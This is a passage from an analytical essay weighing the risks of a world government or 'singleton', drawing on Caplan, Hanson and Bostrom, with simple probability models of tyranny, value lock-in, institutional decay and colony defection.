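He attributes much of this to luck. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he traces the end of these regimes to military defeat or to successors who relaxed the system, often because they knew people in freer countries lived better. In a reader's summary of his view on Econlib, Soviet communism fell because of a loss of nerve among the rulers after Stalin, culminating in Gorbachev.

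A totalitarian state with free neighbours therefore faces a dilemma. If it keeps its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls dangerously behind. If it lets them look abroad, they may lose faith in the system. A world state would escape this dilemma because, as Caplan says in a passage that Assadi quotes, its elites would have no direct evidence of a better way of life, and the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help the regime, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten it.

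A rough calculation shows how strongly a regime's survival depends on succession. Suppose a new leader takes over every twenty years, and each has a one-in-five chance of being a reformer who ends the regime. The regime then has about a 33% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1-in-70,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to cut the risk at each succession to 1.4%. If its leader never died, it would face no successions. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

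He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and said on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours also doubts that lasting totalitarianism is particularly likely, since a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. But a movement that had already united the world for a good purpose would have removed some of that resistance.

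### Whether a decent world government would stay decent

Bostrom's singleton need not be totalitarian, and many national governments control their territory without terrorising anyone. But a government that begins well can change. The post *Singleton* proposes using history to estimate the odds of change. It excludes popular revolutions because a global tyranny with modern surveillance should be able to prevent them. That leaves democracies that became tyrannies, such as those the Fascists and Nazis took over, and tyrannies that improved from within, such as the Soviet Union and China.

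Suppose a decent world government has a chance *d* of becoming a tyranny in each generation, and a tyranny has a chance *r* of reforming. In the long run the world will spend a fraction

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

of its time under tyranny. If *d* is 1% and *r* is 20%, that is about 5%. If reform depends on the example of freer countries, and *r* falls to 0.1% once there are none, the figure rises to 91%. If *r* falls to zero, the first tyranny is also the last, and the chance that it has arrived within 300 generations is 95%. A world government could thus begin as a well-designed democracy and still be very likely to end as a tyranny, simply because only one of the two changes can be reversed.

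Unity might also make *d* smaller. One of Caplan's readers argued that a world government would have no foreign enemy, so a would-be despot would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers. If unity made both changes ten times rarer, the long-run fraction would stay the same. But there is little historical support for this hope. Most Soviet atrocities were against Soviet citizens, and Caplan notes that a totalitarian state can find enemies in people who cannot change what they are, such as the children of aristocrats. Another reader replied that politicians already ignore constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

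The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar point about people "voting with their feet". People who dislike a national government can sometimes leave, and the risk of losing them gives the government a reason to behave well. A federal singleton could preserve some of this pressure by letting people move between regions with different laws, but they could not escape the laws that apply everywhere, which would include its rules on copying.

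### Mistakes nobody could undo

A tyrant isn't necessary for a permanent mistake. Well-meaning founders could fix the wrong values in place, a danger usually called *value lock-in*.

In the past, founders couldn't do this very well. Books get lost or misunderstood, and each generation dies and leaves its affairs to people who disagree with it. Assadi explains how artificial general intelligence might change that. He uses the term for machines that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Such machines could store a detailed description of the founders' values and use error correction to protect it. They wouldn't age, and if their goals drifted, someone could reset them to an earlier state. He adds that people who stopped ageing could stay in power indefinitely.

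Assadi lists these technologies among the reasons humanity might be able to choose its future. Caplan fears that technologies like these would solve the problem of succession. By Assadi's definition, humanity would have chosen its future if "some group of humans" had at one point decided what goals to give the machines. He doesn't say how large or wise the group must be, and he leaves open whether anyone could know enough about the long-run consequences to choose well.

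He quotes John Adams, who in 1787 expected the new American institutions to last for thousands of years and warned that if they "set out wrong, they will never be able to return" except by accident. The constitution drafted that year protected the slave trade until 1808, and slavery remained lawful in much of the country until an amendment abolished it in 1865. Guardians who faithfully held Americans to the values of 1787 would have blocked that amendment. Few people can be confident that their own generation isn't making a similarly serious mistake, particularly about minds that don't exist yet.

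Founders could try to protect a procedure for changing the rules and leave the values open. But the procedure itself needs protection from the competition the singleton exists to control. If every upload has a vote and may copy itself freely, the fitness-maximisers can win any election by multiplying. To prevent this, the founders would have to fix who counts as a voter or how many copies may vote, and either decision could be wrong. Making the constitution very hard to amend would help keep values from eroding, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes.

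### Would it decay?

Hanson doubts that a world government would keep working well. In the Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he grants that it could prevent wars between states, widen trade and deal with global problems such as warming. But he asks whether it would behave like a biosphere, which keeps accumulating innovations, or like an organism, which grows and then ages.

Software usually ages. Each new feature tends to connect separate parts of a program, which makes the next change harder, until the owners replace the program with a new one. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries dominated by a very few firms produce fewer innovations. Empires rise and fall, and Hanson later cited a survival analysis of premodern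 states as evidence that they too decay with time.

In most of these examples something else takes over, whether a new program, a younger firm that wins the customers, or a neighbour that invades the weakened empire. A world government would have no replacement waiting, so it might decay into a long stagnation rather than end. Hanson's prediction is therefore compatible with Caplan's. Overcoming Bias argues both that a harmful world government could preserve itself because nobody outside threatens it, and that it might over-reach and promise more than it can deliver.

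Even slow decay would be a serious problem for Bostrom's proposal, because the authority has to notice new kinds of mind and adjust its taxes before those minds spread. A bureaucracy that needed fifty years to revise its tax code would be useless against uploads that multiply in days, yet it might still be strong enough to stop anyone else from regulating them. If the authority collapsed, competition would return, perhaps among minds far more capable than those it first restrained.

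Hanson has since come to worry about the opposite case. In the Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, because governments seem to become less competent and accountable as they grow. Futarchy, his system of government by betting markets, might remove that limit. He imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to last as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased. It might suppress every rival very efficiently while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. If a government's goal is bad, competent administration makes that goal harder to escape.

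### Bostrom's replies

Hanson ends his post on rot by asking whether it would be enough to keep global institutions very simple, with few connections between their parts. Bostrom describes something similar when he says that a singleton could be a rather minimal structure that hardly disturbs its inhabitants' lives. It wouldn't have to forbid novelty, because it could step in later if an experiment began to threaten its constitution.

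This freedom would reduce the danger of locking in mistakes, since people in different places could try different things and learn from the results. But an authority that seldom intervenes needs nearly the same powers as one that intervenes every day. It has to be able to see what everyone is doing and overrule anyone. A later ruler who inherited those powers could use them much more often without building anything new.

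Bostrom lists more powers for a singleton than one would expect of a minimal state. He suggests that it might restrict the ownership rights of non-eudaemonic entities and forbid the creation of agents with psychopathic tendencies. Whoever applied these rules would decide which minds could hold property and which could exist. A machine that enforced a few fixed rules and took no orders would be harder for a tyrant to capture, but nobody could order it to stop, so any error in its rules would be permanent.

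He also expects that better surveillance and lie detection would make it easier for a singleton to form, and that a series of cataclysms might persuade people that a divided world was too dangerous. Caplan warns against nearly the same sequence, in which "overblown doomsday worries" become the rationale for world government. People who create an authority in an emergency have little time to design its limits, and those who run it have a reason to say that the emergency continues.

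Bostrom admits that a singleton could become a permanent tyranny, but he does not weigh that risk against the ones a singleton would reduce. The comparison depends heavily on how bad a global tyranny could be. In the earlier comparison with Hanson's view, successful control was worth 90 and tyranny 0, so a 5% chance of success was enough to justify control if the unguided future was worth only 4. If tyranny is worth −100 instead, because it would be full of suffering, control needs a 55% chance of success. If the unguided future is also worth 40 rather than 4, control needs a 74% chance.

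A value below zero is plausible. 80,000 Hours says that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly worse, and that an oppressive state might exploit digital minds in ways that make them suffer. But Caplan's account implies that terror was an inefficient way of changing people. Rulers who could edit minds directly might not need it, and their subjects might be content. Such a regime would be less cruel, but nobody would want it to end.

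### Staying in control for ever

Bostrom's plan for settling space relies on loyal colonists whose chance of defecting approaches zero. As the earlier example showed, that isn't enough, because the risks in successive generations must also add up to a finite total. If the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and defection is eventually certain. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum never reaches 0.65, so defection may never happen.

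The number of colonies matters as much as the number of generations. If each of *N* colonies independently has a chance *q* of defecting, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With a million colonies, this gives:

| Each colony's chance of defecting | Chance of at least one defection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
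| 1 in 100 million | 1% |

The colonies would also multiply. If settlers spread outwards at a steady speed, the number of colonies grows roughly with the cube of the time elapsed, so the risk at each colony has to fall faster than the inverse fourth power of time. If it fell exactly as the inverse fourth power, the growth in colonies would cancel most of the improvement, and the total risk per generation would shrink only as 1/*n*, which is too slow.

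Halving the risk at each colony in every generation would be fast enough to keep the total risk small. Suppose generation *n* has *n*<sup>3</sup> colonies, each with a risk of *c*/2<sup>*n*</sup>. The total expected number of defections is then 26*c*, so if *c* is one in a thousand, the chance of ever having a defection is less than 3%. But by the hundredth generation, the risk at each colony must be below one in 10<sup>33</sup>. Error checks on a copied file can reach that level of reliability, but nobody knows whether any test could show with such confidence what a thinking, learning colonist will want in ten thousand years.

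These figures assume that colonies defect independently, but colonists built from a single template would tend to defect together. If the template had a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden flaw that made every colony defect, the chance of any defection would be one in a million rather than 63%, although the expected number of defections would be one in both cases. Varied colonists would defect more often but one at a time, which would give their loyal neighbours a chance to respond.

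Neighbouring colonies could greatly reduce the risk by policing each other. If they caught 99% of defectors before the defectors spread, a million colonies with a one-in-a-million risk each would have only a 1% chance of an uncontrolled defection. However, two colonies ten light years apart would learn of each other's defections ten years late. Each would need enough weapons to stop the other, and would have to trust the other not to use its weapons for anything else.

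The methods that would reduce a good singleton's risk of defection to zero would work equally well for a tyranny. A regime with any fixed chance of falling in each century will eventually fall. With a 1% chance, it would last ten thousand years on average, which is terrible but not permanent. If those methods reduced the chance to zero, there would be no hope of escape. Colonists who wanted above all to obey the tyranny's laws would be the willing servants that Caplan's dictators tried to create by terror. Bostrom could answer that his colonists need to obey only a few basic laws and may otherwise want whatever they like, which is a real difference as long as nobody can add to the laws.

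A government worried about defection could also, more simply, never let anyone leave. One of Hanson's long-standing fears about a world government is that it would decide to prevent the colonisation of the universe. People might then be completely safe from fitness-maximisers, but they would have lost nearly everything outside the solar system.

### Acting now or waiting

Bostrom leaves open what policies people should promote now. His argument implies only that a singleton must be in place before competition does irreversible damage.

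Assadi, who doubts that people can do much about value erosion, measures its tractability as the difference between its probability if nobody tries to prevent it and its probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. If those probabilities were 20% and 19%, that effort would lower the probability by only one percentage point.

The side effects could cancel such a small gain. If a campaign for world government lowered the chance of value erosion by one percentage point but raised the chance of tyranny from Caplan's 5% to 7%, it would do more harm than good unless erosion was at least twice as bad as tyranny. Assadi notes that a global government might also reduce other catastrophic risks, which this calculation leaves out. He still thinks people should consider the idea very carefully before trying to create one.

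Caplan argues more generally for patience, saying that a main lesson from the history of totalitarianism is that moderation and inaction are underrated. Countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while countries that waged "total war" on it often starved. Waiting has a further advantage here, because nobody yet knows whether the default course is dystopian, which minds are conscious or how to verify a promise made by an upload. Anyone writing a constitution now would have to guess at all three, whereas later founders might know the answers.

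But Caplan's comparison is with poverty, where a country that did nothing in 1950 could still try something else in 1970. If fast colonists leave the solar system and nobody can catch them, a later generation can't reverse the decision to wait. Shulman likewise expects uploads to seek a singleton only if they can work out how to form one before dispersal in space makes it infeasible. Waiting makes sense only while it preserves the choice between control and competition.

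Suppose an attempt at global control has a 50% chance of going well today, and another decade of study would raise that to 52%. If there is a 1% chance that someone escapes beyond reach during the decade, waiting gives a 0.99 × 52%, or about 51.5%, chance of success, so waiting is better. If several groups are about to launch and the chance of an escape is 10%, waiting lowers the chance of success to about 47%. This calculation treats an escape and a failed attempt as equally bad. If a permanent tyranny would be worse than an escape, there is more reason to wait.

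Postponing space settlement is a different decision from postponing a world government, and it sacrifices much less. A delay of ten thousand years is only a millionth of the ten billion years that the longest journeys would take. But everyone has to delay together, since even a ten-year head start can decide who gets the most distant galaxies. An agreement that covered only launches to other stars would require much less power than one that controlled all reproduction. Governments might also find it easier to enforce, because an interstellar launch is probably harder to hide than a computer.

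Such an agreement wouldn't protect eudaemonic uploads at home, where copying could transform the population long before any ship was ready. Protecting them would also require limits on copying, and enforcing those limits would again require inspecting every computer. Both the case for acting early and Caplan's objection are stronger here. One compromise would be to have the limits lapse unless the parties renew them. The parties could then abandon a mistaken rule by doing nothing, but a single party that wanted to start copying could also refuse to renew.
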